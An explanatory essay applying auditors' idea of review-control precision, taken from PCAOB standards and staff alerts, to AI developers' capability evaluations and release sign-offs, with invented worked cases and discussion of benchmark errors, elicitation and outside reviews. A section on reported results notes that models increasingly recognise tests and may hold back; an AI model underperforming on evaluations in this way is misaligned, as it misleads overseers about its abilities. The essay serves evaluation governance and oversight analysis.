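# Precision of Review Controls Applied to AI Model Release Sign-offs

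## What do auditors mean by the precision of a review control?

In auditing, precision means how small an error a check could reliably catch, compared with the size of error that would matter. The term is used in audits of internal control, in which an outside accountant judges a company's safeguards against wrong figures in its accounts. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of public companies to assess these safeguards every year, and requires independent auditors at larger companies to attest to the managers' assessment. Many of the safeguards consist of a manager reading and approving a report, so the auditor has to decide whether that reading could have caught a serious mistake.

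Some AI developers have a similar approval process. Before releasing a model, they test it for abilities that could cause severe harm, and a person or committee signs off on the results. The concern is a wrong conclusion about the model rather than a wrong sum of money. No auditing standard covers these approvals. Auditors' writing on precision is about financial reporting, and the idea is easiest to see in an ordinary set of accounts.

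### A sale entered twice

A hypothetical wholesaler of kitchen equipment sells about $48 million of goods a year, or $4 million a month. In June a clerk enters a $600,000 order twice, so the accounts show $4.6 million of sales for the month instead of $4 million. Accountants call such an error a misstatement. A misstatement is material if it could influence someone who relies on the accounts, such as an investor. The company's auditor sets the threshold for materiality at $500,000, so the $600,000 error is material.

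A company that reports a sales total also implicitly claims that the sales took place, that none are missing and that the amounts are right. Auditors call these claims assertions. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of internal control, lists five: existence or occurrence, completeness, valuation or allocation, rights and obligations, and presentation and disclosure. (The PCAOB is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that Congress established to oversee the audits of public companies.) The doubled order makes the occurrence assertion false because one of the two recorded sales never happened. The completeness assertion is still true because every real sale is in the books.

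A control is anything the company does to prevent such errors or find them in time. The wholesaler's software might prevent a doubled order by refusing a second entry with the same order number. In a review control, a knowledgeable person looks for errors in results that have already been prepared. Here the finance manager compares each month's sales with a forecast and asks about large gaps. Her signature on the June report shows that she approved it. Whether she could have caught the doubled order depends on how good the forecast is, how large a gap she lets pass, and whether she looks at one total or at every product line.

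### Three kinds of company-wide control

Auditors of US public companies must follow AS 2201, which the PCAOB adopted in 2007 as Auditing Standard No. 5. Paragraph .22 requires them to test the entity-level controls that matter to their conclusion. Entity-level controls work across the whole company rather than on single transactions. The PCAOB sorts these controls into three kinds by precision in paragraph .23.

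Some controls have an important but indirect effect. For example, honest top managers make errors and fraud less likely, but their honesty does not reveal a doubled order. Other controls monitor lower-level controls. A manager who checks that the clerks are doing their own checks may notice a breakdown, and an auditor who finds her reliable may test the clerks' work less, but the manager's review is not detailed enough to find the errors themselves. A third kind is precise enough to prevent or detect, in good time, misstatements in one or more assertions. If a control of this kind sufficiently addresses the risk of misstatement, the auditor need not test any other control over that risk.

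Only a precise control can be sufficient on its own, because the auditor must conclude for each assertion whether the company would have prevented or detected a material error. Even with honest management and on-time reporting, a report can contain a wrong number. Paragraph .41 tells auditors to judge a control by whether it addresses the risk, not by its label, so a review isn't precise just because a senior person performs it. Under paragraph .68, a control that makes up for a deficient one must also be precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material.

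PCAOB's *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2009), a set of staff views for auditors of smaller companies, describes two reviews that differ in precision. In the first, the chief financial officer of a video game developer looks at a staff accountant's bank reconciliations each month to see whether the accountant prepared them on time, what kinds of discrepancy turned up and whether they were resolved promptly. The PCAOB staff did not expect this review to detect misstatements by itself, because its purpose was to check that the accountant had done the work. In the second, a chief financial officer with ten years at a manufacturer reads weekly payroll summaries. He knows the company's seasons, workflows and budget, and he investigates anything odd. The auditor checks the size of difference that prompts him to act, follows up some of the differences he flagged, and concludes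 that his reviews could detect payroll misstatements.

Even that conclusion was conditional, because the payroll review depended on computer reports and the auditor also had to test the controls that kept those reports complete and accurate. "Alone" in paragraph .23 should therefore be read narrowly, since the reviewer may not need a second reviewer but still needs reliable figures.

Amendments to AS 2201 are due to take effect on 15 December 2026, but they leave the paragraphs on precision and on testing controls unchanged. They revise paragraph .09, on planning the audit, and add a paragraph .99. They belong to a larger package, listed in the Federal Register (2025), that mostly concerns the conduct of audit firms. The package also includes PCAOB's *AS 2901*, which covers what auditors must do when a fault in their own audit is found after they have issued the report. PCAOB (2026) softened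 the package's central quality-control standard in September but kept the December date.

### Six factors

Paragraph .23 makes precision decisive but gives no method for judging it. The PCAOB's staff supplied a list of factors in Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11, *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2013). They were responding to inspection findings. In 46 of the 309 audits covered by a report on the Board's 2010 inspections, about 15 percent, inspectors found that the audit firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on internal control. Inspectors often cited weak testing of management review controls, and some firms had relied on such reviews without asking whether they addressed the risk. The alert is guidance, and its cover page states that such alerts do not establish rules of the Board. An auditor who departs from the factors breaks no rule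 but still has to satisfy AS 2201.

The first factor on the list is the objective of the review. A procedure that serves to prevent or detect misstatements is generally more precise than one that merely identifies and explains differences. Suppose the wholesaler's finance manager asks the sales director why June was so good, hears that demand was strong and writes that down. She has explained the difference, but if she had been looking for errors, she would have asked to see the orders.

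The next factor is the level of aggregation, meaning how far the reviewer has rolled the figures up into totals. According to the alert, an analysis of revenue by location or product line is normally more precise than one of the company's total revenue. The main danger in reviewing a total is that errors can cancel out. If the clerk enters a $600,000 order for ovens twice and leaves out a $600,000 order for refrigerators, total sales are correct, but sales for each of the two product lines are off by $600,000.

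On consistency of performance the staff say only that a control which people perform routinely and consistently is generally more precise than one they perform sporadically. The wholesaler's manager cannot catch the June error in a month when she skips the review. (The alert deals separately with processes that occur only rarely.)

Correlation to relevant assertions refers to how directly a control bears on an assertion. A control with an indirect bearing is normally less likely to prevent or detect errors in the assertion than one with a direct bearing. In the alert's example, a control designed to find errors in the recorded amounts of accounts receivable (money customers owe) might not be precise enough to find errors in the valuation of delinquent (overdue) receivables. Confirming the amounts owed does not show whether customers with overdue debts will pay.

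The two remaining factors apply to detective controls, which find errors after they have occurred. Predictability of expectations is the reviewer's ability to form expectations precise enough to reveal a potentially material misstatement. Criteria for investigation set how large a difference must be, relative to materiality, before the reviewer investigates it. In the alert's example, a control under which reviewers investigate only items near the materiality threshold is less precise, and more likely to miss something material, than one with a lower threshold.

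These two are best considered together because the gap the finance manager sees is the error plus the amount by which the forecast was wrong. The alert does not say this, but it follows from the definitions. Suppose she investigates gaps above $450,000, and true sales can fall short of forecast by as much as $250,000 in an ordinary month. If they fell short by that much in June, the doubled order of $600,000 shows up as a gap of only $350,000, and she lets it pass. She can count on flagging an inflated sales figure only when the error exceeds $700,000, the sum of the two numbers, which is well above the $500,000 that the auditor considers material.

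To make the review precise to $500,000, she would have to lower her investigation threshold to $250,000. That only just works, provided the forecast is never wrong by more than $250,000. If the forecast is less accurate, she can keep that precision only by lowering the threshold further and investigating gaps that come only from forecast error. Otherwise she will miss material errors in some months.

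Small errors can also add up. Two doubled orders of $300,000 in different months would each fall below a $450,000 threshold, even with a perfect forecast, but together they are material.

### Where the list came from

The six factors in the 2013 alert had already appeared, in nearly the same words, in the PCAOB staff views of January 2009. The 2009 version called the first factor "purpose of the control", listed the last two in the opposite order, and did not include the example about delinquent receivables. The staff views have no more legal force than the alert. According to their cover page, they are not rules of the Board and the Board has not approved them.

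At least part of the list appeared in a preliminary version that the staff published for comment in October 2007. The Center for Audit Quality (2007), a body of about 800 audit firms, generally welcomed the precision factors but objected to the one about correlation. It argued that this factor did not help anyone judge precision, because a control aimed directly at a figure may still be too coarse to find a material misstatement, while an indirect control may or may not be precise enough. The staff kept the factor but reversed the wording of its sentence. PCAOB (2009) described all its revisions to the preliminary version as clarifications only.

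The objection has some force, because a comparison of total sales with last year's total bears directly on sales and can still miss a great deal. But the receivables example, which the staff added in 2013, shows why the factor is useful. Even a very fine check doesn't help with the relevant assertion if it tests a different one. Correlation seems to be more a precondition than a matter of degree, because how closely a reviewer looks matters only if she is looking at the right assertion.

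Others who commented in 2007 feared that auditors would treat the list as a checklist. In the final 2009 text, the PCAOB staff answered that the list is not all-inclusive, that no control has to satisfy every factor, and that some factors may matter more than others for a given control. Auditors therefore can't measure precision by adding up the factors a control satisfies. A review with an excellent forecast will still miss material errors if its threshold is ten times materiality.

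### Design, operation and the signature

Under AS 2201, auditors assess a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness separately. A control is designed effectively if it would meet its objective, and could prevent or detect material errors or fraud, when people with the necessary authority and competence carry it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if it works as designed and the person performing it has that authority and competence. A review at the wholesaler that ignored every gap below $2 million would fail on design, however carefully the manager performed it. Even with a sensible threshold, the review would fail on operation if she signed the report without reading it.

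Most of the alert's guidance on precision concerns the design of the control. To judge whether a review can catch material misstatements, the PCAOB staff expect the auditor to understand its objective, the expectations behind it, its level of aggregation and its criteria for investigation. They also expect the auditor to understand the steps for resolving differences, the reviewer's competence and authority, how often the review takes place and the information it uses. To test how the review operates, the auditor selects particular instances of it and gathers evidence of what the reviewer did to identify and investigate significant differences, what she concluded and whether corrections followed.

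The staff wrote that checking for a sign-off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" of whether the control is effective. A reviewer could leave the same initials after an hour's careful work or after ten seconds. In AS 2201, the PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control by the strength of evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking people about the control, watching them perform it, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to support a conclusion that a control is effective.

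If an auditor's own tests of the figures find no errors, she cannot infer that the review control works, since there may have been nothing for it to catch that year. An error that the reviewer missed is evidence against the control, but under AS 2201 a control can be effective even if people sometimes depart from it.

### Four branch controllers and a chief financial officer

The PCAOB alert includes one worked example of such testing. A commercial company has four similar branches. Every month, each branch's controller, its head of accounting, compares expenses such as wages, utilities, facilities and depreciation with the previous year's figures and the branch's forecast. The controller investigates any difference above a threshold that the chief financial officer (CFO) has set in advance, then discusses the results with the CFO, who decides whether the accounts need correcting. The company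 relies on this review to address three assertions about these expenses: existence, completeness and allocation. The auditor treats the review as a higher-risk control, which calls for more evidence, because it covers several assertions and several material accounts.

She first asks whether the control is well designed: whether last year's figures and the forecast are a suitable basis for expectations at branch level, and whether the threshold is low enough to catch misstatements that could be material "individually or in combination". Small errors at the four branches could add up to a material one. If $500,000 were material and the chief financial officer had set the threshold at $150,000 a branch (the figures are invented, since the alert gives none), each branch could understate its expenses by $140,000 without being questioned, and the company's accounts would be wrong by $560,000. The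 auditor also considers whether the controllers and the chief financial officer are competent, and whether a monthly review is frequent enough to stop an error before it has a material effect.

Then she tests how the control operated. For selected months, she obtains the information the controller used, finds out how the controller investigated the significant differences, and repeats the analysis to see whether she flags the same items. She also observes some of the meetings with the chief financial officer or reads summaries of them, and checks what they concluded and corrected. She has also tested the controls over the single computer system that holds both the accounts and the forecasts.

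The example works because wages and utility bills are routine and easy to predict. The staff warn that when accounts or assertions are more complex or less predictable, a review that consists mainly of comparisons with budgets or forecasts might not be precise enough, and the auditor might have to test it together with other controls. Elsewhere in the alert, they give the example of a complicated income tax calculation, where a competent person with authority reviews the whole calculation and separate controls cover its key parts.

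## What would a material error look like in the results behind a model release?

An AI developer relies on its test results to decide whether a model is capable of enough harm to need stronger safeguards. By analogy with a material misstatement in a set of accounts, we infer that an error in those results is material if it would change that conclusion or the safeguards that follow from it.

### Tests, thresholds and elicitation

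A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The evaluations that matter for release decisions cover abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Testers may give the model exam questions, or place it in a simulated company network and count how often it reaches a protected file.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's own policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards or no release. Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model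 at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model at Critical could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

These thresholds are described in words. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Someone therefore has to judge what a score means. The developer's resulting conclusion that the model is above or below the threshold is the capability determination.

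A determination may not rest on a score. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in its report on tests of the new Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

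Where there is a score, it depends on how hard the testers worked to draw out the model's full ability through better prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that what the most advanced systems can do depends on context, prompting and the tools connected to them. A model that solves a task in 30 percent of independent tries will solve it at least once in five tries about 83 percent of the time. Attackers who can recognise a working answer need only one, so a tester who allows a single try may badly understate what the model offers them.

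### Who reviews the results and who decides

OpenAI's main reviewing body is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends the level and type of safeguards a model needs, leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The committee became an independent oversight body, chaired by Zico Kolter, under a change announced in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Kolter was still chair in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board the committee belongs to, added Paul Christiano as a member.

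OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, describes safety reviews before each stage of a model's life, from research through internal use to public release. Determinations may go to the Safety Advisory Group for review, which leaves open whether all of them do.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, internal experts assess the risks of the company's models and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board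 and the trust must approve the report. Risk Reports do not accompany each release, but the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant deployment decisions.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, when a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a written argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release.

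The people with the final say at these companies appear to be in the same position as the finance manager with her June sales report, because others prepared the results they read.

### An invented sign-off

This case is invented, and its policy is simpler than real ones. A developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if a model completes a simulated network attack in 20 percent or more of attempts, restricting its most advanced cyber abilities to customers the company has vetted. The testing team builds an imitation of a small firm's network, gives the model access to one machine, and counts an attempt as a success if the model copies a marked file from a server elsewhere on the network.

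A model succeeds once in 20 attempts. The team reports a success rate of 5 percent and concludes that the model is below the threshold. A release committee that did not run the tests reads the team's summary and signs off.

The 20 percent threshold is four successes in 20 attempts, so a few mistakes would be enough to make that conclusion wrong. If the scoring software had marked three real successes as failures, the correct result would be 4 in 20, which is at the threshold. If it had made only two such mistakes, the correct result would be 3 in 20, or 15 percent, and the conclusion would stand.

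Missing runs work slightly differently, because each one also adds to the number of attempts. If the team had left out three successful runs, the true figure would be 4 in 23, about 17 percent. A fourth would raise it past the 20 percent line, to 5 in 24, or about 21 percent. Wrongly counted failures matter far less. If some attempts failed only because the simulated network had crashed, the team should have excluded them, but 15 of the 19 failures would have to be of that kind to raise the success rate to 1 in 5, or 20 percent.

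So the material error in the invented case is three mis-scored successes or four missing ones. (Chance is a separate problem, since a model with a true success rate of 20 percent could also score 1 in 20 through bad luck.)

### Why there is no money figure

The wholesaler's auditor could set materiality at $500,000 because the accounts and the errors in them are both in dollars. The release committee has no common unit. To put a dollar figure on a wrong "below", it would have to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how many would succeed only because of it, and how much damage they would do. Ziosi and colleagues describe a notable lack of stable scientific consensus on the risks of such systems, so any figure would be mostly guesswork. Most of the losses would also fall on people outside the company and so would not appear in its accounts.

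An error is material when it puts the reported result on the wrong side of the threshold, so its size in percentage points is a poor guide. In the invented case, reporting a true rate of 20 percent as 5 percent is a material error of 15 points. If the model had instead succeeded in 18 attempts and the team had reported 10, the error would be 40 points but not material, because both rates are above the threshold.

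In accounting, too, a numerically small misstatement may be material. Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (1999), from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives as examples a misstatement that turns a loss into a profit and one that affects whether a company has kept to the terms of its loans.

Materiality also depends on which threshold the reviewer is applying. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations, says that its separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal thresholds for training compute. The same error could therefore matter under a company's policy but not under the law, or the reverse. A committee cannot say what a material error would be until it has settled which policy or law it is applying.

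The definition also covers errors that change the safeguards but leave the determination unchanged. For models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its protections to the most likely routes to such weapons. An error in the evaluation results could lead Anthropic to protect the wrong routes even though the determination of "above" was correct.

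The consequences of a determination vary between policies and over time. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy attached required safeguards to each capability level and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. The current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally. It must, however, obtain a full external review if a Risk Report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. If Anthropic wrongly determined that a model was below that threshold, it might therefore never have to get the outside review that could have caught the error.

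### A false "below" and a false "above"

In the wholesaler's accounts, sales that are $600,000 too high and sales that are $600,000 too low are both material errors. In a release decision, the direction of the error matters more. A false "below" means the developer releases the model without the safeguards its own policy requires, and it may learn of the mistake only when someone uses the model to do damage. OpenAI's criteria for the abilities it tracks closely include that the harm would be severe and either instantaneous or irremediable, so a later correction would come too late.

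A false "above" leads to safeguards the model did not need. These can use extra computing power and delay work, as OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 suggests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have cyber abilities at the Critical level. It applied its strictest controls to the model and extended close monitoring to all Astra activity that involved tools. The monitoring system added an estimated 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it covered. Many Astra workloads stopped until the company could move them to more secure systems, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold. A July security incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face had also prompted some of these measures, so the determination was not the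 only cause of the extra computing and delays.

OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that the model was at the Critical level. The controls would have been about as burdensome if further tests had cleared it, but a developer can lift unnecessary controls after better tests, whereas it can't undo an attack.

A false "above" may also harm the public. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. That argument is strongest when the required response is a long halt, and much weaker when it is extra monitoring or a restricted set of customers, as in the invented case.

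One way to deal with the imbalance is to add precautions while the determination is still "below". Anthropic (2026) did something like this in February, when it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed what was then its fourth-level threshold for AI research. The company wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, which covered some of what the threshold would have required, so a wrong "below" would have done less harm.

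### What a reported result claims

Like a sales total, "one success in 20 attempts, below the threshold" contains implicit claims, which can serve as the assertions behind a capability determination:

- The test measures the ability named in the policy.
- The scoring is right.
- The report includes every run that should count.
- Elicitation was adequate.
- The tested version of the model is the one that the company will release.
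- The result is still current.

The list adapts the auditors' idea, and some of its assertions have close counterparts in accounting. A missing run, for example, is a completeness problem, just like a missing sale. Elicitation has no obvious counterpart, since accountants don't have to draw out a sale before recording it.

Public benchmarks, which are shared sets of test problems, show how these claims fail. The best-documented cases concern general skills rather than dangerous ones, but the mechanism is the same. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and a model passes if its fix satisfies a set of automatic checks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit concluding that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. One finding, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), was that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.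 A model can therefore pass by remembering an answer instead of working it out, so the test no longer quite measures coding ability.

OpenAI's auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set. These scoring errors made models look weaker and the leaked problems made them look stronger, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

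FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own collection of hard mathematics problems, needed a larger repair. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, in an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier had been in use for about eleven months by then. Specialists had written the problems, and a reviewer who saw only the resulting percentages could not have noticed the errors. If the invented developer's scoring software had a similar fault, the committee would still see 5 percent.

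Missing runs are harder to spot from outside because they don't appear in the summary. In the invented case, suppose the simulated network crashed during some attempts, and the team deleted those attempts and started again. That would be a reasonable way to deal with broken tests. But if the model had already copied the file in four of the deleted attempts, the "below" would be false, and readers could not tell from the figures in the report.

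In October 2024, reviewing its first year under its policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its dangerous-capability evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several answers, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason step by step before it answers. Anthropic judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models to be low, and said that it had begun to track such gaps. These techniques were already standard, so a reviewer with a list of them could have caught the lapse by asking which ones the team had used.

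A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that models were becoming more likely to recognise tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limitation of its assessment of misaligned models that such recognition may be more common than the company believes. If a model holds back during tests, the result can understate what it can do even when the scoring is perfect and the record is complete. Running the same test more often would not help, because the model could recognise it every time.

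The last two assertions concern time. Developers often test a model before they finish training it, and further training or new tools can add abilities that the test never covered. If the invented team tested a version from early in the month and the company trained the model for two more weeks before release, the 5 percent would apply to a version that customers will never use.

A result can also go out of date without any change to the model, for example when someone finds a better elicitation technique or the threshold changes. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of its policy, to match the danger it had in mind more closely. Anyone relying on an April finding that a model was below the threshold would have to check it against the new wording.

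## Is the reviewer there to find errors or to approve a conclusion?

The first factor on the PCAOB staff's list is the objective of the review. In a release sign-off, the developer sets that objective through the mandate it gives its committee. The developer in the invented case could ask its release committee to confirm that the testing team followed the process, to explain any differences, or to look for a result that would overturn the conclusion. Under any of these mandates, the same people could read the same summary, "1 success in 20 attempts, below the threshold", and sign the same form.

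### Three mandates for one sign-off

A committee that confirms the process uses a checklist and learns only that the work was done, like the chief financial officer who checked that his accountant had done the bank reconciliations. It asks whether the team ran the simulated network attack that its plan required, whether it made all 20 attempts, and whether the head of testing approved the summary. The committee would catch a skipped test or a team that stopped after 12 attempts. It would also catch a test of an old version of the model if the checklist asked for the version number. It would not catch three successful attacks that the scoring software had marked as failures, because the team would have followed the process. It would also miss four deleted successes if the plan let the team start again after a crash.

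A committee can ask for an explanation of a difference only if there is one. Suppose the invented developer's previous model succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts and the newer model in 1 of 20. The committee asks why the newer model did worse, and the team answers that it gives up sooner when a step fails. That may be true, so the committee writes it down and signs, but the answer doesn't rule out a fault in the scoring software, which would produce the same drop. If the previous model had also succeeded once in 20 attempts, the committee would have had nothing to ask about.

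A committee that is trying to overturn the conclusion works out which errors would put the model at or above the 20 percent line. Three successes scored as failures, or four successful runs left out of the report, would be enough, so it looks for those. It reads the records of the failed attempts to see whether the model did copy the file. It compares the 20 reported attempts with a list of every run the team started, taken from the computer system rather than the team's summary. It asks which prompts and tools the team used and has someone else try better ones. The PCAOB staff similarly say that an auditor who identifies overstated revenue as a risk, but doesn't work out how the overstatement might occur, lacks the basis for an informed choice of controls to test.

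This committee's chance of catching an error depends on how many records it reads. If 3 of the 19 recorded failures were really successes, reading 5 of the 19 at random would give it about a 62 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Reading 10 would raise that to about 91 percent. It would have to read 17 to be certain of finding one, because the other 16 failures would be genuine. It could skip the one recorded success, since an error there would lower the result to 0 in 20 and not change the conclusion.

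Even this committee would miss some errors. If the model recognised the test and held back, the records would show 19 ordinary failures. If the imitation network were much harder to attack than a real small firm's, the conclusion could be wrong even if every record were accurate.

### Direct evidence and proxies

A committee can search carefully for errors but check the wrong things, which is why the list includes correlation to relevant assertions. In one of the PCAOB staff's examples, an auditor is worried about the reserve for obsolete inventory, the amount a company sets aside for goods it may never sell at full price. Testing only the controls over goods that have no reserve would not be sufficient. A release committee could make a similar mistake by carefully reviewing only the tests that are easiest to check.

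For a capability determination, the assertion most at risk of being wrong is often that the test measures the ability named in the policy. Direct evidence comes from a person, or the model itself, doing what the policy is concerned with or something close to it. A proxy measures something that tends to accompany that ability, such as knowledge of virology. No auditing text makes this distinction for AI models, but it follows auditors' reasoning about direct and indirect controls.

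*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct public evidence on whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. In this randomised controlled trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, while the other 76 participants had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

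The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference too small to mean anything. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 (a moderate handicap) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

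A reviewer could conclude from this that the models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to make a virus in eight weeks, and that a tripling of their success on a typical task was unlikely. But the evidence, though direct, is too imprecise for her to conclude that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent but observed much lower ones. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks, an effect that a committee might consider material.

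The trial is also weak evidence for other claims. About 40 percent of the participants with AI never uploaded an image to the model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that using the models well may take more skill than participants gained in a four-hour training session. They warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case. The models are more than a year old, the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and a trial of novices can't show how much a model would help an expert.

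The results also show that a committee would be guessing if it explained a difference without testing the explanation. AI models do very well on tests of biological knowledge, yet these novices gained little from using the models. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Knowledge tests may overstate how much a model helps untrained people, in which case a "below" is safer than the scores suggest. Or the participants may not have known how to use the models well, in which case more practised people would get more help and a "below" is less safe.

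Many of the tests that developers report are proxies, which can measure the wrong thing very precisely. Epoch AI examined model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, and found that automatically marked question-and-answer tests made up around 40 percent of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Epoch also noted that these were the only evaluations in use whose results people could interpret clearly and compare easily over time and between companies.

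Proxies are most useful when the model does badly. A model that can't answer questions about growing a virus probably can't coach a novice through the work, but good answers leave open whether it can. Claude Opus 4's better results meant Anthropic "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons, so the company applied stronger protections as a precaution. Opus 4 was one of the models available in the trial, but the trial's result is compatible with more than a doubling, so it doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake.

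Anthropic has since treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having "CB-1 capabilities", its label for significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. When a developer assumes that a model is above a threshold, test results that understate its capabilities no longer matter for that threshold, because the safeguards are already in place. The evidence matters more for the next threshold, CB-2, which concerns new weapons and the rare experts who could develop them.

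Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, its published report on testing the model, lists two automated tests for that threshold. In one, the model models and designs RNA sequences. In the other, it makes predictions about the packaging of capsids, the protein shells of viruses, for the same type of virus that the novices in the trial were trying to make. Both tests measure a narrow skill on a computer, so they are proxies for the work of a weapons expert. Poor results would be fairly good evidence that the model is below the threshold. If the results were good, a committee would need a measure closer to the real ability, such as experts judging the model's help on a whole project.

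Even direct evidence about a model's abilities doesn't show whether its safeguards work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for eleven months, and Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report. Anyone reviewing capability results during those months could have checked every score and found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the filters.

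### What outside reviewers found

In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field was very low. METR agreed with this conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it. If METR had relied on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

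In METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers asked whether Anthropic had explained the evidence for each major claim clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether they themselves agreed with it. They graded an issue as minor if it was very unlikely to change the conclusion, significant if it made a claim meaningfully less certain without affecting the conclusion, and critical if it was likely to affect the conclusion. "Critical" is close to what an auditor would call material. METR raised no critical issues.

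Anthropic's determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. METR called this a significant issue and suggested adding an option below 1 percent. Based on its earlier trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work. In auditing terms, the survey was not precise enough to support "very low".

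Five of the 16 participants had first given an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". The error was not material, since the other 15 had all ended up at the lowest option, but nobody could have found it from the sentence in Anthropic's report. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

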